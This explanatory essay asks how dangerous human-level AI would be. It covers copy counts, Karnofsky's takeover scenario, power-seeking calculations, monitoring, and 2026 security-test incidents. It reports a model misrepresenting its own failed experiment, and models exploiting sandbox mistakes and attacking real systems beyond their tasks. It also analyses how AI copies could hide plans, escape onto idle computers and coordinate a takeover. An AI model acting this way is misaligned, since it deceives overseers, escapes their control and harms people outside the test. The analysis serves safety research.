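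In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six AI models could do its employees' work by giving them 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every result would still have had to be revised or rejected. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having seen many examples of Epoch AI's graphics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that these newer models had not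 met the standard for an employee either.

This is a demanding standard, since most people could not do a researcher's job at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern in the failures: the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at ones that called for judgement. A system can use a computer program to check whether its proof is valid, then discard its mistakes and try again, but no comparable program can check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running.

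### Why keep the idea?

Many writers doubt that any system will ever be at human level in every skill at once. Machines overtake people at different tasks at different times, so by the time a system's weakest skill reaches human level, its strongest will probably be far above it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* calls human-level scientific ability a narrow target, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or skill at mathematics, could carry a system past people.

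This is convincing as a prediction about a system's separate skills. But the Remote Labor Index shows that a system can be superhuman at some tasks without being superhuman overall, and the idea of human-level AI is still useful for thinking about risk. If we assume that a machine is no more intelligent than a person, we can see which dangers would remain. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, a post that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, gives another reason to use the idea. If systems about as good as people at broad skills exist for several years first, superintelligence will arrive in a world that already contains them, which could make a takeover easier or harder.

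The risk from an uneven system depends on what it does well. A system that is bad at making charts but good at breaking into computer networks may be more dangerous than one that is mediocre at both. An uneven system could also make up for some weaknesses by hiring people, as a politician who writes badly employs a speechwriter.

### A person and a program of equal intelligence

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2012), surveys what a mind might gain from running on a computer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a future AI with many of these advantages as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is well above human level. But most of the other features he lists, including speed and the ability to be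 copied, would not require superior intelligence.

| | A person | A human-level AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Making another | Decades of upbringing and training | Copying files to suitable hardware |
| Speed of thought | Roughly fixed | Depends on hardware and design |
| Working hours | Needs rest | Can run day and night |
| Passing on a skill | Slow teaching, with losses | Exact copying between compatible systems |
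| Ageing | Declines and dies | Doesn't age, though its owner may retire it |
| Physical needs | Food and shelter | Data centres, electricity and repairs |
| Legal standing | Can own property and sign contracts | None of its own |
| Body | Has one | Has to use machines or people |
| Oversight | Nobody can copy or reset a mind | Operators can inspect, pause, retrain and retest it |

Sotala notes that raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 over 18 years, while a digital mind can be copied as soon as there is hardware to run it. Amodei expects developers to be able to run millions of copies.

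Copies are less useful for work that people can't easily divide. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction f of a task can be split evenly among n processors, the task runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast. The formula also gives a rough limit for copies of an AI system. If 90 per cent of a project divides neatly and the rest has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies finish it only about 9.9 times as fast as one. They would do much better at reading a million documents. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can already coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents and keep working on an engineering problem for days.

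Even a small lead in speed adds up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster gains more than a month each year. Amodei expects speeds of 10 to 100 times a person's, though he says slow equipment or software may hold the system back. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This ten-million-fold difference in hardware doesn't carry over to thinking speed, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once and a language model needs billions of calculations to produce a word. Users can also pay to make a model faster, which an employer can't do for an employee's brain. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast.

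Bostrom also imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. He says this requires a common format. Current language models can do this only in part. One copy can leave notes for the others, as a person can, but what it learns in a conversation doesn't change the underlying model unless someone trains it again. After that training, every new copy has what the first one learned.

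An AI system depends on the same hardware that gives it these advantages. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which gives governments a way to control them. The law generally treats an AI system as property. Sotala suggests that a system could accumulate wealth for its owner or try to act through a front company, but it would then depend on the people whose names were on the documents.

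A human-level AI could act in the physical world without a body of its own. Amodei observes that people already carry out orders from people they have never met, and that an AI system could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, although real workshops are less predictable than simulations.

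The AI's greatest disadvantage may be that people can experiment on it. They can put a copy through the same situation thousands of times, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average, 3,000 tests have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once. No employer can learn this much about a job applicant. But the calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Amodei warns that models behave differently in different circumstances. Developers can also read every number inside a model, but Aguirre says they can understand those numbers little better than they could read someone's thoughts by looking at their brain.

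### Why has nobody taken over the world?

Everyone who has tried to conquer the world has failed. The forum post *How dangerous is human-level AI?* lists reasons for these failures and covers whether each would also stop an AI system. Its example is a hypothetical system that is about as good as a person at understanding the world and making plans, and whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible.

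Most people don't want to rule the world, because they care what others want or prefer a quiet life. The post's imaginary system has neither motive because of the goal the post gives it. Amodei thinks real models are different. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating one narrow goal. Such a model might share people's reluctance to seize power, though Amodei adds that it could also acquire a power-hungry personality from fiction. Ambitious people also get exhausted, but according to the post, there is no reason to expect this of a machine unless its designers build it that way.

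Fear of failure deters some people from trying to seize power, and it could deter a machine. Suppose a system can make 100,000 paperclips before its engineers shut it down at the end of the year. If a successful takeover would let it make a billion and a failed one would leave it with none, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. A system that wanted no more than 200,000 paperclips would need a chance above one half. The risk of failure therefore restrains a machine with a modest goal much more than one with an unlimited goal.

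Many people who want power lack the skill or resources to get far, and a human-level system might have the same problem. According to the post, whether it did would probably depend mostly on how much access it had to the outside world. People are also fragile, and a system on one computer is even more so, because deleting files is easier than killing someone. But once the system has copied itself elsewhere, it becomes much harder to destroy.

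People can't do much to redesign their own brains, whereas a machine could test changes on copies of itself. But if it resembled current AI, it would have to be as good as the engineers who build such systems to improve itself, and at first it would improve no faster than they could improve it. This limit is less reassuring now that AI does part of that engineering. Amodei says that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next models. Before the system could do without people, it would also have to maintain its own hardware, and it would have an advantage if nobody noticed its preparations.

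Even a capable schemer has to compete with many other people for opportunities to gain power. The winner has to share the proceeds with helpers, and others may tax or restrain anyone who gets too far ahead. According to the post, a human-level system would probably face the same competition, including from similar AI systems. It could start an online business, but there is no obvious reason that business would earn more than others.

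People of similar strength also often prefer sharing to a fight that either side could lose. An AI system would find such a bargain harder to make. If it offered not to attempt a takeover, it would reveal that it had considered one, and its operators might switch it off at once. Neither side could inspect the other well enough to trust its promises. People build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly, but the post doubts that a machine and its operators could do this while either might betray the other at any time.

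The post concludes that a human-level system could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, depending on its circumstances, and that small changes could determine whether it escaped. It also predicts that a system would think of taking over long before it could do so, just as a person can imagine running every business in the world but could run only a few. Developers might therefore discover the intention while it was still harmless, unless the system hid it.

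One reader attributed the success of rulers such as Vladimir Putin partly to luck, and suggested that an AI system might face a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping it. It would then succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Even if a thousand systems tried independently, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about 4 per cent, although the reader thought that one in a thousand might. With a hundred obstacles, a single system would succeed more than a third of the time. The chance of success depends almost entirely on the number of serious obstacles, which nobody knows.

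Another reader pointed out that rulers of empires mostly take over institutions that millions of people built over centuries. No such institution governs the whole Earth, so a person or machine that wanted to rule it would first have to create one.

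## Whether many human-level systems could overpower humanity

A human-level system acting alone would face the obstacles that have defeated every would-be ruler of the world, but a developer that had built one could run many copies at once. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that such copies could overpower humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a person. By "defeat" he meant that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five steps:

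1. Training a system takes far more computing than running it.
2. The computers that trained the first human-level system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
3. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each one.
4. Their numbers and resources would soon rival humanity's.
5. If they worked together against people, they would probably win.

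Karnofsky left the question of motive for later essays. He asked readers to consider what would happen if, "for some weird reason", people kept designing systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, so he thinks they should find AI systems without bodies alarming too. However, the comparison overstates the machines' position, because AI systems run in buildings that people own and on electricity they supply, whereas humans on another planet would grow their own food and nobody on Earth could switch them off.

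### Where 300 million copies come from

Karnofsky adapted his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that the system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computing used in training would then be enough for

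10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of running time. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies side by side. If it took 100 days, they could run more than a billion, but would use up the 300 million years in 100 days.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. At this stage, though, they would equal only about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Cold Takes relies on the third step, in which the copies multiply, for their number to match humanity's.

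Karnofsky projected these figures in 2022 for a system that would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do by working remotely. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the count falls to about 30 million. He also assumed ten times as much computing for training as the report expected anyone to have by 2036. At 2021 prices, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP, that training run would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions taken together would give even more copies, but at a later date.

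### Counting workers by their words

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already run. It compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes in a working day of reading, thinking and writing.

Epoch AI estimated from the chips OpenAI used to run its models that they produced 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, was about 20 trillion. It included about 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sent each day, at an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each, plus use of the models by other companies' software. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

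People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token from GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, may accomplish less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so by this measure an eight-hour working day is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million GPT-5 tokens.

| What counts as a human workday | Tokens | Digital workers at 19 trillion tokens a day |
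|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, if GPT-5 needs few tokens | 800,000 | about 24 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, if GPT-5 needs many tokens | 8 million | about 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The upper bound matches Karnofsky's figure for 2036, and the lower bound is a fifth of the staff of the world's largest employer. OpenAI was using about 44 per cent of its chips to run models. If it had stopped training and research and used all its chips to run models, as in Karnofsky's scenario, the median estimate would have been about 16 million.

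An older method estimates how many human-level systems a company could run by dividing its computing power by what a human brain would need. OpenAI could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day for running models. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

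Part of the gap arises because the simulated brains would run round the clock, matching the hours of roughly 300,000 people who work eight hours a day. The remaining factor of about 20 arises because GPT-5 does a day's work with much less computing than the brain method assumes. But this is true only of work GPT-5 can do. A system that could do everything a person can might need far more computing, and then the lower count would be closer to the truth.

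### Agents on the chips of 2027

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) extended the count from one company to the whole industry. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye calculated how many chips could be equipped with the memory that suppliers were expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

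Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models could run at once. Agents can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

| Estimate | Number | Share of 5 billion people of working age |
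|---|---|---|
| One developer around 2036, projected in 2022 | 300 million copies | 6% |
| OpenAI in 2025, by brain equivalents | 100,000 | 0.002% |
| OpenAI in 2025, by tokens | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | 0.1% (0.01% to 6%) |
| All chips shipped through 2027, best models | 33–171 million agents | 0.7–3.4% |
| The same agents, by working hours | 140–700 million workers | 3–14% |
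| The same chips, cheaper model, by working hours | 8 billion workers | 160% |

These numbers could change quickly. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Seven million workers would become 5 billion in a little over four years at the faster rate, or in about seven years at the slower one. Both calculations depend on chip factories and power stations keeping up.

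A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computers. That forecast concerned superintelligent systems, but a developer of human-level systems would have the same choice. A million copies at that speed do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people, and they have an advantage over those people when each step of a job depends on the one before.

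These estimates count hours or tokens, not finished jobs, so an agent can't yet be counted as a worker. Claude Fable 5.2 matched paid professionals on only 41 per cent of freelance projects. Epoch AI says people can do many tasks that current AI systems can't, however much computing the systems use. If one agent can't tell what a client wants, a million copies of it probably can't either. The 8 billion agents are the least comparable to human workers, because that figure comes from a cheaper model. Even the agents running the best models would belong to many companies, whereas Karnofsky imagined one developer with 300 million copies of a single system.

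### Would the copies act together?

Around 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India, about as many as Karnofsky's first generation of copies. It governed them with roughly a thousand senior officials and an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. The Indians were as intelligent as the British and far outnumbered them, but many worked for the government and few acted together against it. British rule became much harder to sustain once mass movements persuaded people to stop cooperating. A population of hundreds of millions can therefore have very little power or a great deal, depending on how well it coordinates, and Cold Takes assumes that the copies would coordinate.

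Copies of one model do have some advantages over a colonised people. They have the same training, so each can predict fairly well how the others would reason. They could also read each other's notes without misunderstandings over language or custom. Karnofsky says little about how they would organise themselves, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

But identical training does not guarantee that copies want the same thing. If two building firms use copies of one model to bid for the same contract, the copies are opponents, because each tries to win for its own client. Whether their own goals also conflict depends on the kind of goal that training produced. Copies that wanted more paperclips in the world would be united, since a paperclip counts whoever makes it. If each copy instead wanted reward on its own task, they would be divided, just as equally selfish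 twins may fight over an inheritance. Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate when all of them stood to gain, but they would have to agree on how to share the gains.

Large numbers also make a conspiracy harder to hide. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan in a given year, there would be roughly 300 disclosures that year. Even at one in a billion, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one. Engineers who catch one copy plotting also have good reason to suspect every copy of that model, whereas police who arrest a rebel learn little about the neighbours.

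Karnofsky expects disclosures of this kind but doubts that they would be enough. In his scenario, people occasionally catch a system stealing or lying, but they treat it as a malfunction and keep using AI because it is so profitable. Most systems behave well and wait. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then rise together as soon as they see a chance of winning. The comparison is fair, though many revolutions fail because too few people join at the critical moment. AI copies that reason alike would be more likely than people to all act together or all hold back.

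Karnofsky also rejects the hope that a balance of power among different companies' systems would protect people, but only because he assumes the systems would side with each other. Without that assumption, his total includes systems that would work for people during the conflict.

### A hundred Einsteins

The copies would also need work that they could divide among themselves. Research can be harder to divide than work such as baking, because extra researchers may only repeat a discovery, which adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' models of automated research have ignored this limit by assuming that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten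 minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell's alternative is that useful research effort equals whichever is smaller, the amount of research labour or the amount that people know how to use at once:

useful effort = min(R, P).

R is the supply of researchers and P is the number that existing methods can divide the work among. Suppose a developer has 300 million copies of an AI system but can split its project among only a million. Another 300 million copies would add nothing, but a method that could split the work among 2 million would double the useful effort. Trammell calls such methods "parallelization technology" and cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

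How far this limit slows AI research depends on how quickly P grows. If P keeps pace with the supply of useful researchers, AI systems that improve AI could still set off an explosion of progress. If P grows more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate forever. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case is likely. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents just duplicate work.

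Having many copies helps most when they can work separately and check their own results. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof. Searching for faults in software is similar. But copies of one model tend to try the same ideas, so their attempts aren't independent. Trammell remarks that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

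He expects developers to reduce this problem eventually, because they can retrain a model in many directions and can't do the same to a human brain. He also thinks that because copies are easy to create and brief, the number of researchers who can work together could make a large one-time jump when machines replace people, then reach a new limit.

Organising the copies would also be difficult. A manager who suddenly acquired a million skilled employees would have to decide what each should do, in what order, and who should check it. That is fairly easy if they all watch security cameras, but much harder if they are designing an aircraft. The design would then have to go through prototypes, factories and safety tests, which take time however many designers there are. Karnofsky's scenario, in which copies develop valuable technology within a year, is therefore most plausible for software and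 trading, and less so for physical products.

A takeover might not need much new technology. For example, a million copies of an AI system could easily divide the work of persuading a million people.

### Who keeps the earnings?

Karnofsky's third step requires the copies to earn more than they cost. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest that they could, at least at first. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100. When GPT-5 could do the same task, it cost $1 to $10. Even in the least favourable case, a system that charged $50 for $10 of work could pay for five times as much computing as it had used.

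This margin would probably not survive hundreds of millions of copies. Anyone else with the same model could offer the work for $11. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter, according to Epoch AI, and competition passes much of the saving on to customers. Karnofsky notes that each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or trader, but such people are highly paid partly because they are scarce.

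Li and Bye estimate how much demand the copies would need. If AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But for even a fifth of the available computing to serve customers at today's prices, those customers would have to spend between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion. They don't know whether demand will catch up or the world will have more agents than it can use.

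Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. For now, this shortage makes it harder for a population of AI systems to expand on its own, because it would have to outbid paying customers for chips. Expansion would be easier if many computers sat idle. Karnofsky describes a world in which people deliberately run few human-level systems and leave most computers unused. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since a single escaped system could copy itself onto the unused computers. Keeping the number of systems small is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone also guards those computers.

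As Grace points out, the more basic problem with the third step is that the copies' owners would probably keep the money. A developer that reinvested its profits would end up with many more copies, but it would own them and the computers they ran on. Cold Takes suggests that systems could get money and property of their own through human allies, or by secretly using a company's computers for their own projects. Both are possible, but they depend on deceiving or winning over particular people, and having many copies does not guarantee success at either.

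The owner might also be a government. If human-level AI cost anything like $10 trillion to train, a developer would probably need state money, and rival states would see its monopoly as a threat. The government would probably assign many of the copies to weapons, surveillance and intelligence instead of trading, where they would earn less but have much more access to physical force. It would also protect its data centres against foreign attack, which may make them hard for the government itself to disable in an emergency. Rivals would probably build similar systems within a year or two, so the copies would soon include several models serving hostile states. That would make the machines less likely to unite, but it would also make each state more reluctant to switch off its own systems.

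### Electricity, chips and repairs

Karnofsky accepts that if the danger became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. So he thinks the systems would need at least one site that people couldn't easily reach or wouldn't dare attack. The systems might get one with the help of human allies, by hiding what a company's servers were doing, or by using equipment that people had already let them control.

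A safe building would not keep the systems running for long, because power stations need fuel, electricity grids need repair crews, and chips wear out. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a population of 100 million copies would fall to about 35 million in ten years. A grid failure could stop all of them within days. Even if the copies could work out exactly what was wrong with a transformer, they would still need people or machines to repair it.

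Making new chips would be even harder. It depends on a long chain of specialised factories, and the supply of memory already limits how many AI chips the industry can make. To do without people, the systems would need machines to run those factories, the mines and chemical plants that supply them, and the transport between them. Human-level systems would invent and build these machines about as fast as a similar number of human engineers, with the same delays for prototypes and testing.

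The systems might not have to replace human workers, however. Conquerors have usually relied on the labour of the people they conquered. The British in India relied on millions of Indians, who kept working on farms and railways because they needed the wages. AI systems that controlled money, communications or weapons could likewise pay or threaten people to keep the power stations running. The systems' dependence on human labour is therefore a good reason to doubt that human-level AI would soon exterminate people, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could rule them.

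A strike by workers would still be a powerful weapon against machines that could not replace them. But a strike that cut off electricity to the data centres might also cut it off from homes and hospitals, so people would have to agree to endure the outages together. This would give them a coordination problem of their own, and the systems could offer good wages to anyone who went back to work.

### How much thinking would go into a takeover?

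Grace considers the total amount of AI thinking an open empirical question that the usual argument leaves out. AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. She adds that much of the thinking may not pursue goals, and that most of the rest may go into tasks people assigned, which would leave only the remainder for seeking power.

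Suppose that one in ten of Karnofsky's 300 million copies has goals of its own and can spend 1 per cent of its time on them unnoticed. Together, these copies would put in as many hours as 300,000 full-time plotters, still more than the staff of Intel or Google. Starting from Epoch AI's 7 million workers instead gives 7,000. If better monitoring cut the unnoticed time to 0.01 per cent, these figures would fall to 3,000 and 70.

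In Karnofsky's scenario, nearly all the systems would be doing their jobs while they waited, so only a small fraction of their effort would go into preparing. Once an uprising began, they could suddenly put all their effort into it. Monitoring the systems' spare time would therefore limit how well they could prepare, but would give little indication of how many would join in.

How quickly AI takes over the world's thinking also matters. In Grace's scenario, advanced AI does a tiny part of that thinking at first and most of it only after several decades, by which time people have had plenty of practice at stopping machines from grabbing power. In Karnofsky's, hundreds of millions of copies appear within a year because the computers to run them already exist. Epoch AI's counts suggest something between the two. Millions of less capable agents are already at work, so people are gaining some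 experience with them. But a company can replace the model behind all its agents almost overnight. The number of agents could therefore rise gradually while their ability jumped, and the first human-level systems might take over jobs and permissions that people had granted to weaker ones.

The number of copies that could be run is enough to make the first two steps of Karnofsky's argument likely. If a human-level system costs even roughly as little to run as today's models, its developer could have millions of copies working soon after building it, and probably far more within a few years. Together, the copies could also be very capable at work that is easy to divide and check. The later steps also require that the copies share a goal that sets them against people, that they control a good part of what they earn, and that they can either replace human workers or make them obey.

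Whether the systems share a goal matters most. If they do, they could use their numbers to look for money, allies and ways to do without human labour, though they might not find them. Otherwise, 300 million copies would be a very large workforce divided among its employers, as most human populations are.

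## Whether the risks at human level are smaller or of another kind

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a 2023 warning from OpenAI that if a superhuman model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, people could not reliably tell whether it was safe to run. A human-level system is easier to supervise because good programmers can understand code that one of them could have written, but reading it takes time. If a company runs 10,000 copies and each writes as much code as a human programmer, people can only check samples of the work or leave most of the checking to other AI systems.

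A human-level system that tried to take control would also probably fail. It would face most of the obstacles that stop ambitious people, and having many copies would help only if they acted together. A failed attempt would put everyone else on guard. Carlsmith calls a weakness in safeguards "local" if a system that exploited it could do only limited harm, and "global" if people might lose control entirely. Engineers can correct local failures by trial and error, as airlines do after a crash, but after a global failure nobody may be able to correct anything. One human-level system in a laboratory is probably a local risk, but millions of copies running banks and power stations might be a global one.

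### When an attempt would pay

A system that expected to fail at seizing power would usually have good reason not to try. According to Carlsmith, a system will seek power as a means to something else only if it makes plans and acts on them, considers seizing power among those plans, and cares about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to acquire more computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that roughly meet these conditions, because a system needs most of the same qualities to run a business.

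He is less sure that such a system would have enough incentive to try. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her current job, how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances (her ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (her inhibition), how likely she is to succeed, and how much she fears being caught (her aversion to failure).

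A little algebra shows how these factors combine. If a system gives success a value of S, failure F and cooperation C, an attempt with a probability p of success is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. This is better than cooperating only if

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

If a successful attempt to take control is worth 100 to an AI system, a failed attempt 0 and cooperation 40, the attempt has a higher expected value than cooperation only when its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If people raise the value of cooperation to 70, perhaps by letting the system pursue more of its goals, the threshold rises to 70 per cent.

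| | Success | Failure | Cooperation | An attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Cooperation becomes more attractive | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Failure becomes worse | 100 | −100 | 40 | 70% |
| The system dislikes the lying that success requires | 80 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Cooperation is almost worthless to the system | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

A superintelligence with a 99 per cent chance of success would be above all of these thresholds. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI tend to assume a system like this, which could take over very easily and in many ways. Even a dislike of lying would hardly restrain it, since it could look for a way to succeed without lying. A human-level system would have fewer ways to take over and a worse chance with each, so its fears, scruples and satisfactions would matter more. Developers could therefore make it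 safer either by shaping what it wants or by limiting what it can do, just as societies prevent theft both by teaching children not to steal and by locking shops.

The value of a successful takeover also depends on what the system would gain. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the argument, Carlsmith points out that someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it if the only way to get it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons. A takeover would likewise be worth less than 100 if it ruined the power grid, or if the system had to share the rewards with allies that wanted something else.

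A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects misaligned systems to value cooperation at close to zero, because they would share almost no values with people. The last row of the table would then apply, and seeking power would be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success. Whether the reader is right depends on what the systems want. Working as a company's assistant could give a system most of what it wanted if its goal was to work on interesting problems, but not if its goal was to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

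The calculation also depends on the system's own estimate of its chances. A system that put them at 50 per cent when they were really 1 per cent would go ahead, and a failed attempt could still do a great deal of damage. Poor odds therefore protect people better against losing control than against being harmed.

### Unauthorised attacks during security tests

Breaking a minor rule can be worthwhile for a system even when attempting a takeover isn't. If its only aim is to finish a task and a restriction blocks the way, stopping is worth no more to it than trying to get round the restriction and failing. In the formula, C then equals F and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

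Several incidents in 2026 roughly fit this description. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, so the models may have attacked real targets by mistake.

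Models also went beyond their task in another test that month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project. The developer rejected it, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

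The institute says its test conditions don't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 doesn't apply to everyday use. It has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, according to iTnews, and is building real-time monitoring into future tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider search of the company's recent tests of unreleased models. Some models had exploited mistakes in the setup of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems, but none of these cases had compromised anything outside. A system can cause incidents like those in July without outperforming people overall or wanting power. In a report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks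 but did not believe it had dangerous coherent goals.

So far the known harm has been slight, and developers have been able to respond. Anthropic has built a monitor for cases where a model unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the model's action, ends the task and alerts a person. But people can correct a mistake only after they notice it, and searching old transcripts would be too late if a system had already done something irreversible.

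Some AI company employees are more worried than the public record might suggest. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These are opinions, but the employees know about tests that outsiders haven't seen.

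### Capable enough to dominate, but still in need of people

Human-level systems might be less able than a superintelligence to control people, but they might have more reason to try. A very weak system could not dominate people, and a system that could do all its own work and had nothing to fear from people would have little to gain from dominating them. Bales calls the range between these the "Goldilocks zone". A system with uneven abilities might also fall in this range, if it were good at seizing power but bad at repairing its own servers.

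The case for a distinct danger at human level depends on there being a zone in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still need them. Bales doubts that we can take this for granted. Any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need them. Systems might also pass through the zone quickly, or find it easier to use the labour of other AI systems. If a system outgrew its need for people, it might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest.

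But those who have no use for people's labour can still harm them. Spanish colonists forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí, while settlers in North America, who mostly wanted land, drove the inhabitants away. AI systems with no wish to control people could likewise ruin them by competing for resources, and this danger remains even at the highest levels of capability. Greater capability would therefore remove a motive for domination but could make dispossession easier.

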